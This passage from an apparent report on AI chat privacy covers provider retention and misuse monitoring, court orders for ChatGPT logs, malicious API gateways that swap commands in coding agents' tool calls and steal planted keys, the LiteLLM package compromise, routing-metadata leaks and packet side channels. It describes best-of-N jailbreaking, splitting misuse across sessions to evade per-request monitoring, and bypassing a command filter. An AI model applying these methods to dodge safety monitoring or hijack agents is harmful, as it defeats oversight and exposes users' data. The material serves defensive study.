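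Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A filter that checks each message without retaining it can't detect the series. Attackers running espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread their work over many sessions and accounts, and each piece may look like ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of stolen credentials, where comparing activity with the company account's normal traffic may be the only way to detect the thief.

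OpenAI accepts the same premise. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. The argument is plausible, but neither company's announcement gives the number of attacks that message-by-message checks missed and stored data exposed, so outsiders can't tell how much a month of storage improves safety.

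Anthropic knew the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to its risk report, which Channel Insider quotes. Anthropic says its customers generally saw the value of monitoring, but many could not reconcile the storage with their obligations. A company that lets a new vendor hold its data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and arrange audits. Rules may also bar an AI company's reviewers from seeing certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

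OpenAI was the first to respond, previewing Private Safety Processing on August 19. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related conversations together. If they find a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, while the customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share any text.

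Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards about two weeks later, together with Claude Fable 5.1. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers and consulted every American bank that regulators class as globally important. A customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage.

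CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* treated the announcement as a reversal. It is a reversal in where the data is stored, but as The Stack pointed out, customers still have to store it so that Anthropic's systems can monitor it. Under both companies' schemes, provider-designed software reads the conversations after the model has answered. The new promises are about which people can read them and who holds the copy.

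By late November 2026, the two companies' terms differed less than their announcements suggested. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a default retention period of 30 days for six models, including Fable 5.2, added on November 9. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was due to reach customers in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications, under a temporary arrangement that Anthropic could change or withdraw.

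OpenAI now documents zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as a standard option for customers who set up their own storage. But it reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after telling them in writing. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which human reviewers cannot read unless the law requires it. It may instead keep the requests that its classifiers flag and have people read them, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. These terms therefore allow OpenAI to require much of what Anthropic required in June.

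The dispute has changed little for individuals. The June rule still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise plans, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes zero data retention as an option for eligible API customers.

### Twenty million conversations for a copyright case

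The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and later sought ChatGPT users' conversations as evidence. According to OpenAI, the newspaper demanded 1.4 billion of them in May 2025. It also asked the court to make OpenAI retain every conversation indefinitely, including those users had deleted. OpenAI says it fought the request and restored users' control over deletion.

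The dispute then narrowed to a sample of the logs, according to National Law Review. In July 2025 the news organizations asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed by its own software, and the plaintiffs agreed. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and, on November 7, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, and OpenAI complied.

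OpenAI objected mainly that the order covered people with no connection to the case. According to The Decoder (2025), it told the court that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, it argued that courts do not let someone who sues Google read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. OpenAI also said its search proposal would give the newspaper relevant chats without exposing everyone else's.

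Wang took a broader view of relevance. OpenAI's defence is fair use, the American rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles may help show how people use ChatGPT in general. She accepted that users had a real privacy interest, but judged that it was protected well enough by the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the lawyers could do with the material. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that when she refused to reconsider in December, she said OpenAI had failed to show how users' privacy was at risk under those conditions.

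Stein was reviewing Wang's rulings for error, not deciding whether he would have made them himself. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He found no precedent that required a court to choose the least intrusive method. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, reasoning that would apply to nearly any cloud service.

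The sample came from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. It excluded API customers and the business and education versions of ChatGPT, as OpenAI told users at the time. If the pool held 20 billion conversations, each had a one in 1,000 chance of being selected. But someone with about 700 conversations in it would have had an even chance of at least one going to the lawyers.

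The Reddit experiment by Staab and colleagues suggests that removing names does not fully protect the people in such a sample. The stronger safeguard here is a legal limit on access to the chats, which only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and their technical consultants were to see. OpenAI says it set up access controls to prevent them from copying or printing irrelevant material.

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that OpenAI's own storage caused the problem. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data", he says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. This is too simple, because users expect to find their old chats, but Kriger is right that a court can't order a company to produce data it no longer has.

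In a larger order on March 9, 2026, Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Her short order left the full reasoning for a later opinion. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the conversations as anonymous and "recently discovered", and report that the two sides were to discuss privacy protections at a confidential conference. By its account, Anthropic also agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in a separate lawsuit.

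Strangers have also seen chats without a court order. *OpenAI slams court order*, a news report on the November ruling, notes that ChatGPT conversations had appeared in Google search results and in Search Console, Google's tool for website developers.

### Chats as evidence against their authors

Police and opponents in ordinary lawsuits want a named person's chats, whereas the copyright plaintiffs wanted a large sample and had no interest in who wrote it. Waldvogel and De Vynck searched public records and local news reports and found 12 court cases in the previous two years that cited chatbot logs. The true number is probably higher, because neither police nor civil litigants have to present everything they collect.

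Authorities sometimes seek user data from the provider. A court in Maine issued the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data, in U.S. v. Hoehner, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to government agencies, over four times as many as a year earlier. About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so this was about one account in ten million.

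More often, the police look at the suspect's phone. The defence lawyer Michael Price told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people agree when officers ask, although they generally have the right to refuse unless there is a warrant. A student in Missouri let the police search his phone after someone damaged 17 cars in a campus car park. Officers found that he had asked ChatGPT that night whether there was any way "they could know it was me". He pleaded guilty. Zero data retention at the provider doesn't stop someone with the unlocked phone from reading the chat history on it.

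Civil cases can expose more intimate material. A teenager sued several social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers put into the court record a conversation in which he had asked ChatGPT to help him understand a remark by his father. His own lawyers said the logs had no bearing on the outcome. But claiming damages for distress gives the other side a reason to look for everything the person has written about it.

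Altman has argued that conversations with AI deserve legal protection like that given to conversations with doctors and lawyers. American courts have not generally granted it. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled against Bradley Heppner, a financial executive who had used Claude to think through his defence after learning he was under investigation for fraud. Investigators found the chats on his devices under a search warrant. The judge held that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult it. The second point matters because privilege can extend to an outside expert who helps a lawyer give advice, according to NAAG (2026), the association of American state attorneys general. The ruling therefore leaves open whether privilege would apply if a lawyer had told the client to use the chatbot.

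Trying to hide evidence can hurt a person's case. In Michigan, a former employer sued a tyre salesman, whose lawyer volunteered a complete search of his client's devices. The search found a conversation in which the salesman had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still recover an email he had deleted a year earlier. The judge called his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had deliberately withheld information, and ordered him to pay part of the employer's legal fees.

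## What gateways and routers can read and record

Zero data retention is an agreement between a provider and its customer, and it does not bind a gateway that relays the customer's requests. If the letter-writing app reaches its model through a gateway, the gateway's operator can read the blood test and decides for itself what to keep. An operator that keeps no text may still keep a record of which model answered. If a router picked that model by reading the request, the record can give some indication of what the person asked.

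### Why a gateway holds readable text

The developer enters the gateway's address instead of the provider's, so TLS treats the gateway as the intended recipient. The gateway then decrypts the request and encrypts it again for the provider. Xie and colleagues note that any relay of this type works this way by design.

A request may pass through several gateways. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends requests through the gateway OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. All four can read the request, but the developer chose only the reseller and cannot see the rest of the chain.

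Most people use a gateway to avoid holding several accounts, to switch to another provider when one fails, or to get around restricted or expensive direct access where they live. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. They also report more than 240 million downloads of the packaged version of LiteLLM, open-source software that companies use to run their own gateways.

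A gateway can also change what it relays. This matters most for AI agents, because the model's answers to them can contain tool calls, which are instructions to run a command or install software. No major provider signs its tool calls, so the agent cannot check that a command came from the model.

### A test of 428 gateways

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 gateways from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify. They collected another 400 free gateways from public online communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which draws on the full paper, they opened an account with each gateway and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains any damage. The agent worked on programming tasks and ran every command that came back, while the researchers monitored its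 network connections, files and running programs. They also exposed canary credentials to the gateways, which were working keys planted to see whether anyone would use them.

In the study, a gateway counted as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or software package with one that an attacker controlled. One of the 28 paid gateways and eight of the 400 free ones did so. Seventeen free gateways received a planted key for Amazon's cloud that someone later used, and one free gateway emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

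Two of the nine were designed to avoid detection. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other misbehaved only when an agent was running commands without asking its user, and only on projects in certain programming languages. A short test would probably have missed both, and other gateways in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers never set off.

None of the 28 paid gateways misused a planted credential, but this is weak evidence that paid gateways are safer. If they misused credentials at the same rate as the free ones, about 4%, a sample of this size would still show no misuse roughly three times in ten.

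The study could detect only misuse that left a trace. A gateway that stored all conversations but never used them would have looked honest, so the study gives no estimate of how many gateways would keep a copy of the blood test.

### Where the traffic went

Liu and colleagues also set traps to learn how traffic moves between gateways. In one, they leaked their own OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups where gateway operators trade access. People used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the researchers could see more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the traffic. They could not always tell whether a gateway operator or someone else had picked up the key.

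Next, they set up poorly secured relays on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. These drew more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts, and strangers built the relays into working gateway chains. About two billion tokens passed through them. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and 99 different credentials in readable form. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so anyone controlling the relay could have run their own commands on the user's machine. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers.

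The users in those sessions had presumably signed up with another gateway and could not have known that their files were passing through a research project. An honest gateway can therefore expose its customers' data if it buys access from a careless supplier.

### What would and would not help

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users can install without a provider's help. They used artificial examples, so the results may not carry over to real traffic. The best was a filter that blocks commands unless they download from approved sites and install approved packages. It stopped all 1,000 attacks in the main test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time in a simple follow-up test. Software that flags unusual commands caught 89% of plain attacks and about half of the disguised ones, and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless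 commands. The third defence, a local log, doesn't prevent attacks but helps a user work out afterwards what data passed through a gateway.

The researchers prefer that providers sign their answers, so that an agent can reject any tool call that a gateway has changed. The gateway would still read the request, because it handles the request before the provider signs anything. The sealed gateway that Xie and colleagues propose would also hide the text from the operator.

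The sample is weak evidence about established services. It came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free gateways. The researchers left out invite-only gateways and those sold to large companies, and they did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM. A company with a public name, contracts and paying business customers has much more to lose from stealing a key than an anonymous seller on Taobao. But it can also read requests, so its customers depend on its honesty and security.

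### The LiteLLM compromise

On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically on its own code. Someone had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system fetched the latest version without checking it. The scanner ran in an environment that also held the long-lived passwords for publishing new releases.

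The malicious code searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords, access keys and similar secrets, and sent them to the attacker. The security company Wiz saw attackers testing the stolen secrets and exploring victims' cloud accounts, in some cases within 24 hours (cited in Williams, *AI Autopsy*, 2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists credentials, but not conversations, among the data the code collected. A stolen provider key may still expose conversations if the provider stores files or answers that the key can retrieve.

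LiteLLM says the danger lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. PyPI's figure fits the download count better, because people normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or at most about 80,000 times in 40 minutes. The number of victims was probably well below 119,000, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service and users of its official packaged version were not affected.

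Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the incident to dependency confusion, in which a build system mistakes an attacker's package for another of the same name. But Datadog Security Labs, PyPI and LiteLLM all describe a compromise of the genuine package. Checking the name before installing would therefore not have helped, but pinning an older version would have.

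A company that runs its own gateway no longer has to trust an outside operator, but it must protect all its provider keys in one place. LiteLLM has since had other flaws. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes one, fixed in August 2026, that let anyone with an ordinary user key make the gateway send its provider keys to a server of their choice.

### The choice of model as a record

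Many gateways include a router that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Lo reports in *Auto Router v1.97* that one LiteLLM customer with more than 450 users cut its costs by 51% over 270,000 requests. The router has to read the request to judge its difficulty, and LiteLLM's version can also read earlier turns of the conversation.

RouteLLM, an open-source router, estimates the probability that a strong model's answer to a request would beat a weak model's. It was trained on people's votes on pairs of answers. The operator sets a threshold, and RouteLLM sends requests that score above it to the strong model. Other routers sort requests by subject. vLLM Semantic Router, for example, labels a request as health, law or another field, and the operator can assign a model to each label.

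In both designs, the choice of model depends on the text, so a list of choices reveals something about the text even if nobody saved it. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) set out to measure how much.

Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms, using their documentation and source code. At least six (OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Kong, Cloudflare, Helicone and Amazon's AWS) can record which model each request used, in a form that can be linked to the caller, without keeping the text. OpenRouter and LiteLLM do this by default. AWS also logs by default who called which model through its main interfaces, but not the token counts. OpenRouter returns more detailed routing information, described in its *Router Metadata*, only to callers who ask for it.

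In an OpenRouter organization, every member can see the model, cost and timing of everyone else's requests. Administrators of a LiteLLM gateway see itemized records for each user, and a finance department may see totals per person. If the person in the example asked about their blood test through a gateway at work, colleagues might be able to see which model answered, even with content logging off.

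### Comparing requests of the same length

The records often include token counts, and sensitive requests differ in length from others. Chen therefore asked what more an observer who already knows a request's length can learn from the choice of model. The study used about 1.7 million real English-language requests from WildChat, the public chatbot collection described earlier, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection.

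For each sensitive category, Chen divided the requests into ten bands by length. The expected rate is the share of non-sensitive requests in each band that went to the strong model, averaged according to how many of the category's requests fall in that band. In symbols,

gap = p − (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₁₀q₁₀)

where p is the share of the category's requests that reached the strong model, each w is the share of those requests in one band, and each q is the strong-model share for non-sensitive requests in that band. Chen set the threshold so that half of all non-sensitive requests went to the strong model. With RouteLLM, 19% of medical requests did, compared with 52% of non-sensitive requests of similar length, a gap of −33 percentage points.

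Chen ran the same test on notdiamond-0001, an older open router that chooses between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Requests | RouteLLM gap (points) | notdiamond-0001 gap (points) | Status of the RouteLLM result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, all test requests | −32 | −28 | Preregistered |
| Harassment, new prompts only | −19 | −17 | Post hoc |
| Self-harm, all test requests | −24 | −10 | Preregistered |
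| Self-harm, new prompts only | −19 | −3, could be zero | Post hoc |
| Medical | −33 | −15 | Preregistered, but exploratory because of poor labels |
| Sexual | +10 | −5 | Preregistered as a secondary test |
| Violent | +7 | −5 | Preregistered as a secondary test |

"Preregistered" here means Chen wrote down the test and the criterion for success before running the test. A post hoc analysis is one Chen added after seeing results, which leaves more room for chance or choice to shape the outcome. Chen kept the protocols in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates.

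The post hoc figures for harassment and self-harm are nevertheless the better ones. People often paste the same prompts into public chatbots, and 61% of the harassment requests in the test data repeated a prompt from the data Chen had explored beforehand. Removing the repeats shrank the gaps to 19 points, still well above the 10-point criterion Chen had set. The medical gap fell only from 33 to 31 points when Chen counted each distinct prompt once.

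The medical results have a different weakness, because language models decided which requests counted as medical. For harassment, self-harm, sexual and violent content, Chen used labels from OpenAI's moderation software that came with the data, but these didn't cover medical requests. In checks on samples, about 70% to 75% of the requests the models marked as medical really were, short of the 85% Chen had required. One of those checks relied on another AI model's labels instead of a person's. Chen therefore treats every medical result as exploratory. Their direction is probably right, because it held up in simulations of labelling errors on the LMSYS data, but their size is uncertain.

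The table shows that routers don't consistently send sensitive requests to weaker models. RouteLLM sent sexual requests to the strong model 10 points more often than comparable requests, while notdiamond-0001 sent them there less often. An observer would have to learn how the particular router handles such requests.

Knowing which model was chosen also does not always reveal much beyond what the token count does. Token count alone separated harassment from other requests fairly well, and adding the choice of model improved the separation only slightly. The choice of model helped most for medical requests.

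Chen used RouterBench, a set of exam-style questions with known answers, to test whether routers send medical questions to weak models because weak models answer them just as well. Both routers sent questions on medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law to the weak model 13 to 42 points more often than other questions. A perfect router, given advance knowledge of where the strong model would do better, showed gaps of only 1 to 11 points, so most of the difference does not seem to improve accuracy, at least on exam questions. The first comparison was preregistered and the second was post hoc.

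### Twenty choices and a guess about a person

A single routing choice is weak evidence that a request is medical, since many non-medical requests also go to the weak model, but the evidence accumulates over many requests. Chen tested this on WildChat, where a scrambled network address links requests from the same place. Chen compared users whose requests were at least one-fifth medical with users who made no medical requests.

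Half of the users served to train the attacker, who then saw only how many of each remaining user's first 20 requests had gone to the strong model. If that number is k, the score is

k × log(a/b) + (20 − k) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

where a is the share of strong-model choices among frequent medical askers in the training half, and b is the share among users with no medical requests. RouteLLM makes a smaller than b, so the score rises as k falls. In practice, the attacker ranks people by how rarely they reached the strong model.

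Chen measured success by AUC, here the chance that the attacker ranks a randomly chosen user who made medical requests above a randomly chosen user who made none. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The attacker reached 0.71 with RouteLLM, compared with 0.54 from message lengths alone. Chen had preregistered 0.75 as the threshold for success, so the test failed. The 0.71 is also only exploratory because the medical labels were poor.

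vLLM Semantic Router's choice is the subject label, so a high AUC was expected. It was 0.92, which is probably too high because the router's labels had helped decide which messages the labelling models read. A router that keeps sensitive requests on the device and sends the rest to the cloud creates a similar signal.

An AUC of 0.71 is too low to pick out individuals reliably. In the test, users with no medical requests outnumbered frequent medical askers by about 16 to 1, so most people on a list of the highest scorers would probably have made no medical requests. An employer might use such a list anyway, and could suspect people of having health problems because they ask their chatbot simple questions. The attacker also had the unusual advantage of knowing the right answers for half of the users, although a manager could approximate this from what colleagues have said about themselves.

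Showing only totals instead of the itemized log would help little. The 0.71 was already obtained from a total, and in a second comparison on a different split of the users, the full log raised the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.74.

These figures describe two small open routers and one subject classifier. Not Diamond told Chen that it has not actively developed notdiamond-0001 for several years. Nobody has published the same measurement for a commercial router, and Chen's planned test of OpenRouter's router was still pending in October 2026.

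### Making the choices less revealing

The most successful defence in Chen's tests, which Chen calls parity, sends the same share of requests in every category to the strong model. If half of all requests of a certain length go to the strong model, the system sends it the highest-scoring half of the medical requests of that length and the highest-scoring half of the remaining ones. The router's scores still determine which medical requests go to the strong model, but no longer how many.

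With accurate labels, parity almost eliminated the medical gap on WildChat. On RouterBench it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and made the routers 2% to 4% cheaper to run, though gaps of up to 6 points remained. These RouterBench accuracy and running-cost figures are post hoc. RouteLLM's small accuracy change is also weak evidence that parity preserves accuracy, because the undefended router already did 1.3 points worse than random choice on RouterBench and had little accuracy to lose. The perfect router is a better test, and parity left its accuracy unchanged at 82.1%.

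Parity is difficult because it needs accurate labels. When a lightweight classifier replaced the evaluation labels, parity removed only about half of the medical gap. The system also has to identify a request as medical before it can hide this, so it creates a more sensitive label than the one it protects and must avoid logging it. Even with the evaluation labels, an observer who saw 20 choices still reached an AUC of 0.60, possibly because people who ask medical questions also differ from others in their other requests.

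Chen tried several simpler approaches, and each had a different flaw:

- **One group for all sensitive topics.** Equalizing the average rate let opposite errors cancel out. On RouterBench, RouteLLM's medical gap went from −24 points to +14, while its psychology gap shrank only from −42 to −14.
- **Random choices.** Replacing half of the router's decisions with coin flips halved both the gap and the router's estimated benefit. It lowered the AUC for 20 choices only from 0.72 to 0.69.
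- **One model per conversation.** Reusing the first choice throughout a conversation also lowered the AUC only to 0.69. Fixing one model per user lowered it to 0.60, but then the router no longer responds to what returning users ask.
- **A limit on each user's total.** This rule kept the number of strong-model choices close to half of a user's requests. Medical askers gathered at the lower limit, where 60.5% of them stood after 20 requests under the tightest version, compared with 34.4% of users with no medical requests.

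Chen's main preregistered defence combined such a limit with parity using the cheap classifier. It failed all four of its criteria, which covered the gap, the guess about users, the router's benefit and the budget.

A stricter rule, which Chen added post hoc, makes the router send exactly one request in each pair to the strong model. After 20 requests, every user has ten strong-model choices, so the total contains no information. But the router still chooses freely for the first request of each pair, and the second always gets the opposite. An observer with the full log can ignore every second entry and read the router's original decisions from the rest. Doing so gave an AUC of 0.73 after 20 requests, even though the rule had removed about three-quarters of the router's estimated benefit.

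Cryptography that hides a request from the router would not by itself solve this problem, because the gateway may still log which model answered. Deleting the log would keep that information from anyone who asks for it later. Chen recommends that gateways set a time limit on these records by default. LiteLLM currently keeps its spending logs unless an administrator sets a limit, so someone guessing about an employee's health could draw on requests from years ago.

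## What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted traffic

The owner of the café's Wi-Fi can't see the routing records in the gateway's logs or decrypt the blood test request. But data crosses a network in small units called packets, and the owner can record the size and arrival time of each one. Packet sizes and timings are side channels that can reveal the topic of a conversation and, under favourable conditions, something close to its wording.

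### Why a streamed answer leaks

Most assistants stream their answers, which means the server sends each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as the model generates it. TLS makes each message longer by a fixed amount, so the size of an encrypted packet still depends on the length of the text inside.

Suppose a server adds 100 bytes of formatting and encryption data to every token, and four packets arrive with sizes of 104, 107, 109 and 109 bytes. Subtracting 100 gives token lengths of 4, 7, 9 and 9 characters, counting the space before each word after the first. Both "This result suggests diabetes" and "Your parcel probably vanished" fit those lengths, so an eavesdropper learns very little from four packets. But an answer of several hundred tokens produces several hundred sizes, and far fewer sensible texts fit all of them. The gaps between packets add further clues. A local model doesn't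 send its answer over the network, although the software around it may produce other network traffic.

In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of answers and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

### Looking for one topic

An eavesdropper can identify the topic without reconstructing any text, by training a classifier on the traffic that the same model produces when it answers questions about that topic.

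*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested this on 28 models served by 11 companies. The target topic was whether money laundering is legal. The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of the question, and they sent each version to every model 100 times. For background, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained three types of classifier to separate the two groups by packet size and timing, and tested them on 20 versions of the question held back from training.

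Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and would have been about 50% for guessing in this test. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. Scores were lower on Google's models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's (71% to 78%), possibly because some of these services send many tokens at once.

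The test was easier than real surveillance in one respect, since all 100 versions ask nearly the same thing and their answers were probably very similar. The blood test request combines a medical question with a letter to an employer, so its answer would look less like the answer to a typical question about diabetes. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper who watches one person for weeks gets more than one chance.

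Traffic can also reveal what kind of task someone is doing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten small models on their own server and gave them 60 prompts of six kinds, including summaries, code and logic puzzles. A classifier using only the answer's traffic identified the kind of prompt 67% of the time for prompts it had not been trained on, compared with 17% for guessing. Using only the size and timing of the request, accuracy was 52%, mainly because a text to be summarized is longer than a puzzle. In a separate test with teams of AI agents, one agent's traffic was enough to identify the team's task from ten possibilities 67% to 78% of the time.

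### One target among 10,000 conversations

A classifier that does well on a balanced test can be almost useless when the target is rare. Suppose an internet provider monitors 10,000 conversations, one of which is about the target topic, and its classifier catches such conversations half the time. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are about the target. Over many batches of this size, it is

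precision = 0.5 / (0.5 + 9,999 × f)

where f is the false alarm rate, the share of other conversations that the classifier flags by mistake.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per batch | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 83% |

McDonald and Bar Or made the same kind of projection, assuming 10,000 background conversations for every target. They report 100% precision for 17 models when the classifier detects a fifth of the targets, and for eight of those models when it detects half.

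These figures are less certain than they look, because the researchers did not test 10,000 background conversations per model. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half of the targets instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,340 background questions, a fifth of the 11,716, would produce that 10.5%. The 100% figures therefore seem to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms on about that many questions. With a sample of that size, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 800. At that rate, a classifier that catches a fifth of the targets would have a precision below 2%.

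McDonald and Bar Or call for a conservative reading of their projections. But a classifier with low precision can still do harm. A government that has the resources to question dozens of people to find one who asked about the topic may accept low precision, and most of the people it questioned would never have asked about it.

### Answers that arrive in bursts

Many providers speed up the writing phase with speculative decoding. A small model or a simpler method drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once. When the draft is right, several tokens come out together instead of one. Predictable passages therefore arrive in bursts, and anyone on the network path can see the pattern of bursts, which depends on what the model is writing about.

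*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) shows that an eavesdropper can use the timing of encrypted traffic alone to identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with more than 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, an eavesdropper could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used packet sizes to estimate how many tokens the model produced at each step. They assumed a medical chatbot and an eavesdropper who knows the 50 questions that people might ask it. With the server more than 1,500 miles away, they identified the question 78% of the time when the model's answers varied little from one run to the next, but only 24% of the time at a more random setting. Guessing would have been right 2% of the time.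 With three other speculative decoding methods, accuracy fell to between 19% and 40% when users rephrased the questions.

Packet sizes were also a more reliable signal than timing. A timing attack that Wei and colleagues tried on the same server identified 14% of the questions, and 6% when they simulated a busy server.

One speculative decoding method, REST, leaks information to ordinary users as well as to eavesdroppers. It drafts tokens by looking up similar passages in a store of existing text, so a user who sees a burst of tokens can infer that the passage is in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 word sequences in three hours from a store built from 120,000 ChatGPT conversations. A provider that filled such a store with its customers' chats would expose each customer's chats to the others.

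### Reconstructing whole conversations

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover both the question and the answer from two kinds of trace in the encrypted traffic, the number of tokens that arrive together and the number of characters in each token or group of tokens. They tested six set-ups that expose these traces in different levels of detail. They first measured how often a classifier could identify the topic of a medical or legal conversation from ten options.

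| Set-up | Character lengths visible for | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | Each token | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's API | Each group | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4o's API | Each group | 73% | 81% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o's API | Each token | 92% | 89% |
| Chatbot on the researchers' own server | Each token | 92% | 90% |
| API on the researchers' own server | Each group | 87% | 86% |

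To reconstruct a conversation, the attacker starts with questions they have already put to the same application and retrieves the ones whose traffic looks most like the conversation's. A language model then writes an answer whose tokens fit the observed lengths, and a second model guesses the question. The attack repeats this three times, using its best guesses as new examples.

Zhang and colleagues scored how closely each reconstruction matched the original in characters, words and meaning, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted an attack as successful if the similarity, averaged over the question and the answer, was at least 0.5, so "recovery" here does not require an exact copy. About 95% of the attacks met that standard.

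The medical results are weak evidence for such a high rate. The researchers built the questions from a standard form and the records of invented patients, so the questions were very similar. The examples the attack first retrieved scored 0.94 for the meaning of the question and 0.86 for the meaning of the answer, and reconstruction raised the question score by at most 0.02. The average retrieved example would have passed the 50% threshold even without reconstruction.

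The legal results are more impressive. Character similarity between the reconstructed and real answers rose from 0.42 to between 0.49 and 0.94, depending on the set-up. At the upper end, an eavesdropper would have recovered the answers almost word for word. The questions were harder to recover, and their similarity in meaning rose only from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58.

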